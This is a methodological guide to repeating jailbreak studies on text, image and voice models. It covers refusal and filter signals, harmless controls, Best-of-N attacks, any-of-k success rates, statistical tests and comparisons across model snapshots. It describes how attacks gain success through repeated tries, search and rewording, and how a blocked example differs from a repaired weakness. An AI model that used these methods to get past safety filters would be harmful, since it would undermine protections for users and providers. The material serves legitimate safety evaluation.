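| Where | Signal | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Stop reason `refusal`, with a policy category | Blocked |
| Claude API | Stop reason `refusal`, with no category | Unclear, so report it separately |
| Claude app | A notice that the model has switched, or a paused conversation | Blocked |
| GPT-Live API | Moderation error and speech that breaks off | Blocked |
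| GPT-Live API | Session closed with the reason `content` | Blocked |
| GPT-Live API | Session closed with the reason `expired` or `connection_lost` | Technical failure, so repeat it |
| ChatGPT Voice app | A spoken safety message, or the conversation ends | Probably blocked |
| OpenAI API | `identifier blocked` error | Blocked, and the test should stop |

The second row is needed because a stop reason can be ambiguous. Anthropic says that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both produce the stop reason `refusal`, and that the category identifies the classifier. But the category can be empty when a refusal doesn't fit any of the named policy areas. A model may also decline in ordinary prose, and those responses belong under "refused".

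Testers have to read the reason given in an API response as well as its status, because a status of `incomplete` doesn't always mean that a filter stopped the answer. In the forum thread *Issues with gpt-realtime today?*, a customer posted a response that OpenAI's system had marked `incomplete` with the reason `max_output_tokens`, which means the answer had hit its length limit. A slow reply is even weaker evidence of a filter. OpenAI says API requests may take longer during an extra safety check, but they may also take longer because the service is busy.

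Apps provide fewer of these details. They may show a notice or play a message, but they don't normally give the user a stop reason or a category. A study of an app will therefore record more attempts as "refused" when a filter may have stopped them.

The signals work best alongside harmless controls. A team could proceed like this:

1. Fix the settings that can alter the input or the model. Turn off fallback and noise reduction where possible, choose a `detail` level, and have the API reject oversized images.
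2. Make a harmless twin of each attack input. It should have the same format, such as the same image size and typeface or the same voice and length, and the same accompanying text. Only the request changes, to an innocent one with a known answer.
3. Send the attack inputs and the twins in random order, and repeat the first few twins at the end. If they worked at the start and fail now, the account may have been restricted.
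4. Save the complete response to every attempt, including error codes, the stop reason, the model name and any partial answer.
5. Sort the attempts by signal first and by wording second. Set aside any answer from a model other than the one requested.

Arithmetic or geography is a safer topic for the main set of twins, because a harmless biology question might set off a broad biology filter. That result is worth knowing, but it is different from finding a filter that reacts to the picture's format.

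When a classifier stops a model partway through an answer, the partial text may already contain the forbidden content. Anthropic advises developers to discard this text, which is sensible for a product, but a jailbreak study should have the judge score it. The study should still count the attempt as blocked, and report how often the partial text contained forbidden content.

OpenAI lets developers save a GPT-Live conversation and start several new sessions from the same point. A team could record a harmless opening once, then continue one copy with the attack and another with its matched counterpart. Both would start with the same history, which is hard to arrange in a live conversation.

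An invented example shows how the counts help. In March, a team sends 100 attack images to the assistant Vela, once each, and 30 succeed. In September, only 10 succeed. The last three columns show three ways this could happen. For simplicity, every answer to an attack image contains forbidden content.

| Outcome | March | September: new filter | September: safer model | September: images shrunk |
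|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 | 62 | 10 | 10 |
| Refused | 50 | 18 | 70 | 17 |
| Misread | 10 | 10 | 10 | 63 |
| Answered | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **ASR** | **30%** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Harmless twins blocked (of 100) | 0 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless twins misread (of 100) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 60 |

A paper that gave only the ASR would report the same fall from 30% to 10% in all three cases. With a new filter, most attack images never get an answer from the model, and the filter also blocks 31 harmless pictures, so it seems to react partly to the format. With shrunken images, Vela can't read most pictures, harmless or not, and an attacker who used larger lettering might do as well as in March. The model itself has clearly begun to refuse more only in the middle case.

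The team can also leave out the blocked and misread attempts and calculate how often the model answered the rest. In March it answered 30 of 80, or 37.5%. In September the figure is 36% with the new filter, 12.5% with the safer model and 37% with the shrunken images. This rate is closer to the model's own behaviour than the ASR is, but it still depends on which requests the filter blocks, and filters don't block requests at random. If the new filter mostly stopped requests that the model would have refused anyway, 36% is too high an estimate for the full set. If it mostly stopped requests that the model would have answered, 36% is too low.

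The "refused" row has a similar weakness, because some filters may leave no signal. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4V text detector doesn't mention any code that would have shown users when it had acted. A refusal from that system could have come from the detector or the model, and four counts wouldn't have separated them. The blocked count is therefore best read as the minimum number of prompts the filters stopped, and the refused count as the maximum number the model itself refused.

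## Repeating the attack when answers vary from call to call

The same image can get a refusal on one call and a forbidden answer on the next, even if the provider has changed nothing. A team that repeats an attack needs to know how far its result could differ from the original by chance, and needs enough questions and tries to tell that variation from a real change.

### Why the same input gets different answers

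Part of the variation is intended. Before each token, the model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and the system converts the scores into probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues give the formula for the probability of token i at temperature T:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, one that begins a refusal (logit 2) and one that begins to comply (logit 0). At a temperature of 1, the system picks the complying token 12% of the time. At 0.5 that falls to 2%, and at 2 it rises to 27%. At a temperature of zero, the system takes the token with the highest logit, so it should refuse every time.

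In practice, a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

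The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ is lost to rounding, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The logits for one customer's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

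When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which gives providers a reason not to use them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. Customers can't control this on a closed model, since successive requests may go to different machines.

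### What a fixed seed can do

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, but it can't remove the rounding differences. When OpenAI introduced a `seed` setting in 2023, it promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a returned code called `system_fingerprint` all matched. The fingerprint identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. Microsoft offers the same two fields on Azure and warns that longer answers are generally less repeatable even with a seed.

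Researchers probably can't count on a seed parameter. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer describes it as deprecated in OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. Another thread, *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, reports that the newer interface doesn't support it. Microsoft's seed parameter was still in preview in late 2025. Some current models don't accept a custom temperature either, so a team may be unable to run an old script with its original settings.

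A seed and a fingerprint are still worth saving where they exist. A changed fingerprint can explain a changed answer, although OpenAI says the fingerprint also changes when the customer changes the request settings.

### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this variation changes a refusal into something else. Larsen sent 876 harmful text requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label.

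At a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of requests still got more than one label across the five seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1. Some of these flips came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at a temperature of zero, but the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those requests. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so a team that wants repeatable scores should check the judge's settings as well as the target's.

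Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and the 15 requests about self-harm were the most stable. Some requests flipped between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

These are small open models, so the percentages may not hold for GPT-6 or Claude. The study also used plain requests, and a jailbreak may move more requests close to the border between refusal and compliance, where answers are most likely to change from call to call.

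### Recordings that worked once

Some attacks send many slightly different versions of a request until one succeeds. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to text, images and speech. Its speech attack sent up to 7,200 altered recordings of each of 159 requests. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, it succeeded on 71% of the requests.

The researchers then sent each recording that had succeeded on that model back to it another 200 times, at a temperature of 1. On average, a recording worked in only 15% of calls, and about half of the recordings worked in about 2% of calls or fewer.

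If that average applies to all of the roughly 113 requests on which the attack succeeded, a second team that sent each successful file once would expect about 17 successes. Even if Google had changed nothing, the team would report that the attack now works on about 10% of the 159 requests instead of 71%.

Images and text were somewhat more reliable. Successful images worked again in 25% of calls on average across six models. For text, the paper's main discussion gives 30%, close to the 29% average of the six models' figures in its table. The table's caption gives 32%, and 47% at a temperature of zero, where the listed figures average 33%. At that temperature, successful texts tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever.

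The low rates are partly a selection effect. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 recordings once each. Ten of them work half the time, and the other 990 work 1% of the time. The attacker should expect about five successes from the first group and about ten from the second. All 15 go into the paper as successful attacks. When somebody sends them again, they work 17% of the time on average, but the median recording works only 1% of the time. Hughes and colleagues measured a similar pattern.

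The same thing happens whenever an attacker searches against the target and keeps whatever works, including when software optimises an image this way. Correcting for it takes little extra work. After the search, the attacker resends each successful input in fresh calls and reports the new success rate along with the original one.

Tiny differences between audio files can also affect the success rate. Hughes and colleagues regenerated their successful recordings with the same settings. The new files sounded identical, but more than half of their waveform values differed slightly, and the average success rate fell from 14.57% to 9.66%. A team that rebuilds recordings instead of obtaining the originals should expect a lower success rate for this reason alone.

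### One try or ten

If an attack works with probability p on each try, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

any-of-k success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 56% in five tries and 80% in ten. Two teams testing the same model in the same week could therefore accurately report success rates of 15% and 80%, if one sent each request once and the other sent each request ten times.

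Published comparisons have given some attacks more tries than others. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own text attack and 31% for a rival. The paper's own attack had 392 answers per request in which to find a success, while the rival had one. An attack that succeeds on a request only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

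The formula assumes that p is the same for every request, which is almost never true. In the Best-of-N study, the text attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 33.5% of requests after 50 tries. If every request had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have reached 56% after 100 tries. It reached only 41%, presumably because the remaining requests were harder to break. After 10,000 tries it was 78%.

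When p varies between requests, the any-of-k rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the requests, where pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at request i succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of these chances with a Beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 is set by two parameters, α and β. The table compares three sets of requests, each with an average p of 15%.

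| How the chances are spread | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 15% chance | 15% | 80% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 1.7 | 15% | 47% |
| 30% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest have none | 15% | 30% |

For a given average chance of success per try, the any-of-k rate is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable. A published any-of-k rate therefore limits what that average could have been. Gong and colleagues' 34% on GPT-4V was an any-of-ten rate. The average chance per try was only about 4% if all requests were equally vulnerable, but 34% if about a third of them always worked and the rest never did. A later team that sent each request once could have got anything from 4% to 34% on an unchanged model, before allowing for sampling error.

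That still doesn't explain the 0.07% that Chen and colleagues measured. Even with one try per request, a 4% chance of success on each try, and Llama Guard missing many of the successes, they should have counted about 23 successes in 1,445 requests, but they counted one.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. When Feng and colleagues compared two text attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that was weaker on a single try overtook the other at 15 tries. In their model, the share of requests for which every try has failed shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of tries and is large. With α = 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve that share. They used 100 tries per request to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract (the introduction gives 1.25). The method can help estimate what a persistent attacker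 could do, but it requires the number of successes for each request, which many papers don't publish.

The effect of temperature depends on how successes are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests and found that the single-try rate stayed near 20% across most settings. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. If a second team uses the original number of tries but can't set the original temperature, its any-of-k rate may differ from the original even if its single-try rate matches.

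They also sent plain requests, with no attack, to one of these models 50 times each at a temperature of 2. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, also with about 50 tries but with a different judge. So a success rate that counts any success in 50 tries shows little about an attack unless the plain requests also got 50 tries.

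### Seventeen successes out of 50

The figure of 34% on GPT-4V came from 50 questions, so it stands for 17 successes. Another 50 questions of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different number. A 95% Wilson interval shows the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For p̂ = 0.34 and n = 50, the centre is 0.351 and the half-width is 0.127, so the interval runs from about 22% to 48%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but fails when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For 0 successes in 50, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the attack can never work, while the Wilson interval runs up to 7%.

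Suppose a later team sends the same 50 questions, with the same number of tries and the same judge, and gets 8 successes, or 16%. The interval for the new result is 8% to 29%, which overlaps the old one. This overlap doesn't rule out a significant difference, because two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap somewhat.

A direct comparison of the two runs can ignore which questions succeeded. Together they had 25 successes in 100, so the pooled rate is 0.25 and the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 2/50) = 0.087. The observed difference of 0.18 is 2.08 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.038. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small numbers, gives 0.063. Only the first p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Basing a claim on whichever test gives the preferred answer would be a mistake, and the two results together are weak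 evidence that the success rate fell.

If the original study published a score for each question, the later team can do better by pairing the results. Questions that succeeded both times or failed both times say nothing about a change, so the exact McNemar test looks only at the others. If nothing has changed, each of those was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The totals of 17 and 8 are compatible with several patterns:

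| Succeeded both times | Succeeded only in the original | Succeeded only later | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 0.064 |

In the top row, all nine questions whose results changed did so in the same direction. If either direction were equally likely, the probability of that would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.004, which is strong evidence of a real difference between the runs. In the bottom row, the two runs agree about as often as unrelated runs would, so pairing the results by question gains nothing. The original authors can therefore make later checks much more powerful by releasing the result for each question as a column of ones and zeros.

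### How many questions are enough

A team can work out the required number of questions before making any calls. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with an unpaired test, each run needs:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%. For a fall from 34% to 20%, p̄ is 0.27. The numerator is (1.231 + 0.521)² = 3.07 and the denominator is 0.0196, so each run needs about 157 questions. With only 50 questions per run, the test would detect the fall about 35% of the time.

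The later team can't make up for a small original study by adding questions. If the original had 50 questions, even an unlimited number of new ones would leave the power below 70%, because the old result remains just as uncertain. Pairing each question's old and new results helps more. If 17% of questions stop working and 3% start working, about 78 pairs are enough to detect the same 14-point fall.

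### Thirty questions asked many times

Extra tries are easy to make, but repeating a few questions doesn't widen the range of questions tested. The 2024 study of ChatGPT's voice mode used 30 questions in about 1,000 conversations, so its results are good evidence about those 30 questions and much weaker evidence about forbidden questions in general.

Plain questions, with no attack, succeeded 7 times out of 30 in each of the three synthetic voices. The choice of voice made no difference in any category, so the extra recordings apparently added almost no information. A 95% interval based on 7 of 30 (12% to 41%) therefore probably reflects the uncertainty better than one based on 21 of 90 (16% to 33%).

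The attack succeeded in 70 of 90 conversations, which came from running three versions of it on the same 30 questions. If the 90 outcomes were independent, the confidence interval would be 68% to 85%. If the three outcomes for each question always matched, it would be 60% to 89%. The correct interval is probably between these two. Results for single categories are much less certain because each category had only five questions. Even if all five succeed, the interval is 57% to 100%.

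A short formula separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a team asks n questions m times each and averages all the results, the variance of that average is:

V/n + W/(nm)

V measures how much the chance of success differs between questions, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a question. More tries shrink only W/(nm). With the Beta distribution from the earlier table, V is 0.0425 and W is 0.085. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is then:

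| Questions | Tries each | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 6.5 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 4.1 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.1 points |

Asking 300 questions once each gives an estimate about twice as precise as asking 30 questions ten times each, with the same number of calls. Beyond ten tries per question, extra calls add almost no precision.

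More tries do help, however, if the team just wants to know whether the model now responds differently to the same 30 questions, because the differences between questions cancel out. The result applies only to those 30 questions, since a provider may have improved its handling of some topics and not others.

A few tries give only a rough idea of how vulnerable the model is to a single input. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) paired harmful questions with a photo of a panda and collected 40 answers to each pair from MiniGPT-4. The number of successes per pair ranged from 0 to 40. For one pair, they estimated the success rate ten times from fresh samples. The estimates ranged from 0% to 80% with five answers each, from 30% to 60% with 20, and from 37.5% to 60% with 40. This spread is about what theory predicts for an input that works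 half the time, because the variance of each estimate is p(1 − p) divided by the number of answers, where p is the true success rate.

Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers per request when using a majority vote to label the request as refused or not. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single answer matched the majority of five 90% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95% of the time. But a majority vote is a poor rule for jailbreaks because an attacker needs only one forbidden answer. It would count a request as safe even if the model gave a forbidden answer on two of five tries.

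### A protocol for the repeat

For a typical image or voice attack on a closed model, the following plan should be affordable and precise enough to be useful:

1. **Questions.** Use every question from the original study, so that the results can be paired. If there are fewer than about 160, add similar ones and report them separately. The added questions can't strengthen the comparison with the original, but they give the next team a better baseline.
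2. **Tries.** Send each input as often as the original study did, or ten times if that is more. Don't stop at the first success. If money is short, cut the tries on the added questions before cutting the number of questions.
3. **Controls.** Send the plain requests, without the attack, the same number of times and at the same settings, mixed in with the attack inputs and spread over the same days.
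4. **Counting rule.** Use the original rule for the comparison and also report the average single-try rate. If a question succeeded on s of m tries, its estimated any-of-k rate is 1 − C(m − s, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two successes in ten tries give 20% for one try and 78% for five, so a ten-try run can be compared with a study that used any smaller number.
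5. **Searches.** If the attack searches for a version that works, run the search first and then send each winner at least 20 more times. Keep the two success rates apart.
6. **Interval.** When each question has a single yes-or-no result, including an any-of-ten result, use the Wilson interval. For an average over several tries, use a bootstrap: draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the tries for a question together, recalculate the rate, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.
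7. **Comparison.** Choose the test before making any calls. For yes-or-no results, use the exact McNemar test if the original scores are available for each question and Fisher's exact test if they aren't.

With 160 questions and ten tries, this comes to 1,600 attack calls and 1,600 control calls, plus any calls used for search. That is manageable through an API if the provider doesn't restrict the account first. In a voice app, where someone may have to play every recording to a phone, it would take weeks. A team testing an app could send each of the 160 questions once and repeat only the original ones, for ten tries each.

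## Deciding what a lower or higher success rate shows

A team that repeats an attack will rarely get the published success rate. The difference may come from chance, the scoring, the inputs, the target, the filters or the model. Outsiders can't directly test whether the provider has fixed the weakness in the model or made it worse. They can only reach that conclusion by ruling out the other explanations, so it belongs last.

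### Six explanations, checked in order

| Possible cause | Evidence that would settle it | "Undetermined" if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A significance test on both sets of results, paired by question where possible | The original study was too small to separate the two rates |
| Judge or counting rule | One judge scores the saved answers from both studies, with the same number of tries | The original answers are gone and a different judge could produce a gap this large |
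| Inputs | The original files, or new inputs that match the published rate on an open model | There are no original files and no open-model result |
| Target | The same dated snapshot both times, or records that identify two different ones | The original study recorded only a product name |
| Filters | Counts of blocked, refused and misread attempts from both dates, plus harmless twins | The original study counted only successes |
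| Model | Refusals rise or fall while everything above stays the same | A filter could have acted without leaving a signal |

A team that can't clear a row should report the result as undetermined and list the explanations that remain.

A gap between two success rates often has more than one cause. In an invented example, a study reports that an image attack on the assistant Vela succeeded on 40 of 100 requests, with five tries each and human judges. A later team sends the same images once each, uses an automatic judge and counts 9 successes. Chance can't explain a fall that large. The team then repeats the run with five tries and gets 18. It also runs its automatic judge on the original answers and counts only 30 successes. With the same number of tries and the same judge, the comparison is 30 against 18, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The remaining gap could be due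 to chance, so the lower rate can be explained without assuming that Vela changed.

The same order works when the new rate is higher than the published one, but the likely causes differ. The new team may have allowed more tries or used a more lenient judge. Its version of the attack may be stronger than the original; one attack rebuilt in *Jailbreak Foundry* scored 20 points higher than the original. Its account may also have looser restrictions.

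*Speak Out of Turn* (2024), a study of multi-turn text jailbreaks, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a target model has changed. The researchers obtained forbidden answers from Google's Gemini Pro through the API on 14 February 2024. When they tried the online version a week later, it blocked some of the cases, including some requests it had no reason to refuse. They suspected that Google had noticed the problem, but the online version may have been stricter than the API all along. The cause is undetermined without API calls repeated on the later date, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

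Chance and scoring can't account for all of the fall from 34% to 0.07% on GPT-4V. The inputs were probably sound, since the two papers' rates on LLaVA roughly agree after a correction for the judge. But it isn't certain which model the later paper attacked, and the API version is no longer available, so here too outsiders can't find out whether the rest of the fall came from the requests, the model version, a filter or the model's training.

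### What the 2023 snapshots showed

For a while in 2023, OpenAI offered several dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at once, so researchers could send the same attack to versions they knew to be different. The results of those tests are old, but they are still some of the clearest evidence of how much versions can differ.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June snapshots of both models. They asked each question plainly and again with one popular text jailbreak, and labelled the answers to the plain questions by hand. The table gives the share of questions each model answered directly.

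| Model | Plain, March | Plain, June | Jailbreak, March | Jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak in three months, while neither change in GPT-3.5's results is clearly more than chance. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the plain questions, so it had become stricter in general, not just against one well-known prompt. Chen, Zaharia and Zou thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but retraining could also explain their data.

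Automatic scoring can make a change in formatting look like a change in ability. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" reports that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions also became shorter, falling from more than 600 characters on average to about 140. An automatic jailbreak judge could score a change like that as a change in safety.

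*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, pointed out that a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. Similarly, a model that starts refusing a request it used to answer may still be able to produce the forbidden content.

Two other studies also tested a third snapshot of GPT-3.5, from November 2023. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a text study by Xinyue Shen and colleagues, tested 55 hand-written jailbreak prompts from online communities on 390 forbidden questions. In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), Takemoto used the same questions and snapshots, with 24 of the collected prompts for each question, and also ran an automated attack that generated new inputs against each snapshot.

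| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Plain question, average | Hand-written prompts, average | Hand-written prompts, any of 24 | Newly generated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 77.2% | over 80% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 66.1% | over 80% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 51.3% | 81.0% |

The first two columns of percentages come from *Do Anything Now* and the last two from Takemoto. Both studies found that the old prompts had weakened by November, but *Do Anything Now* found a fall of 85% and Takemoto a fall of about a third. The counting rule probably explains much of the difference, because Takemoto still counts a question as broken if only one of the 24 prompts works.

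The scoring seems to have differed as well. In Takemoto's study, 34.4% of plain questions to the November snapshot succeeded at least once in 25 tries. In *Do Anything Now*, a single try at the same questions on the same snapshot succeeded 41.6% of the time. Extra tries can't lower a success rate, so Takemoto's judge was probably stricter, even though it used a criterion from *Do Anything Now*. A difference between one study's March figure and the other's November figure would therefore reflect the judges as well as the model.

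The success rate for the plain questions stayed at about 41% while the rate for the hand-written prompts fell sharply, so the November snapshot had become stricter about those prompts but not about the questions themselves. On GPT-4, by contrast, both rates had fallen.

### Updates can weaken a defence too

The full results from Evertz and colleagues' ten OpenAI snapshots suggest that attacks can also gain strength over time, although these studies could be read as showing only declines. The rates come from about 1,000 attempts per snapshot to extract a secret, using 16 types of text attack, so they don't measure how often the models produce harmful content.

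| Model | First snapshot tested | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023) | 16.11% (January 2024) | |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023) | 8.05% (June 2023) | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023) | 2.13% (January 2024) | 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024) | 0.10% (August 2024) | 0.20% (November 2024) |

The jailbreak success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo more than tripled from one snapshot to the next, far more than chance would produce in 1,000 independent trials. On GPT-4o, successes fell from about ten to one, which is probably a real change. The later rise from 0.10% to 0.20% is a single extra success, so it isn't evidence of a change. The changes within GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are also small enough to be chance.

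The success rates of hand-written jailbreaks fell sharply on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, so a team that tested it that winter could reasonably have reported that OpenAI had strengthened the model. But the next snapshot was much more vulnerable, at least to Evertz and colleagues' attacks. A low success rate on one version therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on the next, and a team that gets a higher rate than the original study hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

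### The same 726 prompts on two generations of models

The snapshot studies all used text. The main evidence on images comes from *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026), a study from the data company Appen. Professional testers wrote 726 adversarial prompts, 363 with an image and 363 text-only equivalents. The researchers sent all of them to four models and later to a successor of each. Human raters scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings.

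All eight models in the study are named products, and GPT-5 is openly a different model from GPT-4o. The study can therefore show only how much safety varies from one generation to the next, not the effect of silent updates.

| Models | With image | Text only | All prompts | All prompts, moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
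| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

The first three columns of rates come from the paper's appendix. The last is a recalculation from its counts of ratings.

The paper also gives a second, conflicting set of rates for the older models. In the results section, GPT-4o's rate is 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text. But the changes the paper reports for the GPT models, up 18 points with images and down 4 with text, match only the rates in the appendix. Using the results section's figures, the text rate would have risen by about 22 points.

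The appendix is almost certainly right. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) first reported the tests of the older models and gave GPT-4o raw rates of 8% and 30%. It also gives 6.7% as a statistical estimate for GPT-4o across both kinds of prompt. Somebody may have copied that figure from the wrong table, though that doesn't explain the 4.3%.

The definition of success matters more than this slip. Ford and colleagues define the rate as successful attacks divided by all attacks. But for seven of the eight models, the overall figure equals the share of individual ratings above 1, so every "mildly harmful" rating counts as a success. If only ratings of 3 or higher count, GPT's overall rate falls from 15.2% to 12.7% instead of rising from 19% to 27%, while Claude's rises under either threshold. The stricter threshold seems closer to what most people mean by a successful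 jailbreak.

Refusals explain part of this reversal. Stock refusals such as "I can't help with that" account for 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o but 0.4% of those for GPT-5. GPT-5 nearly always engaged with the prompt, usually harmlessly. Raters found mild harm in its answers more often than in GPT-4o's, and extreme harm less often.

The raters changed too. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so each older answer received about 16 ratings, compared with 12 for each newer one. The number of ratings has little effect on an average, but a different panel may have different standards. One of the paper's statistical models includes 29 participants, the sum of the two panels, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second panel was quicker to see mild harm, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would look worse than they were. Asking that panel to rate some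 of GPT-4o's saved answers would have tested this.

Comparisons within one panel avoid this problem. The first panel found harm in 30% of GPT-4o's answers to text prompts and 9% of its answers to image prompts. The second found almost no difference for GPT-5. A stricter panel might raise both of GPT-5's rates, but a difference in strictness probably doesn't explain why GPT-5 lacks the 21-point gap. The best-supported finding is therefore that GPT-4o resisted image prompts much better than text prompts, and that GPT-5 didn't.

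Ford and colleagues couldn't determine why, because they used the models through their APIs and couldn't see the providers' training or moderation layers. An image filter could have caused some of GPT-4o's refusals. Among the factors in the six explanations, the target clearly changed and the judges probably did, but the roles of the filters and the model are unknown.

### A repaired weakness or a blocked example

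An attack that used to work may now fail even when a team uses the original image, the right target and the same judge. The provider may have repaired the weakness, or it may have blocked only that example, as Vela's provider did.

The strongest argument that a lower success rate reflects a general repair is that the change often affects inputs nobody would have put on a blocklist. When GPT-4 became harder to jailbreak in June 2023, it also answered fewer questions asked without a jailbreak, which a list of known jailbreaks wouldn't affect. On the November snapshot of GPT-3.5, the success rate of 129 prompts from smaller online communities fell from 64.4% to 16.2%, almost as large a drop as for the famous prompts. Providers also have good reason to aim for a general repair, since they know attackers can make new files.

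If a system refuses even harmless questions when they are attached to a known jailbreak prompt, that suggests it has blocked the example rather than repaired the weakness. *Do Anything Now* combined the prompts that had stopped working with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the November snapshot still refused, so it was reacting to the prompt and not to the forbidden question. Automatic rewording then raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, whereas a real repair should have survived a change of wording. But the rewording apparently continued until a version did better than the original, which makes a recovery more likely to appear, and even the best method regained only about half of the loss.

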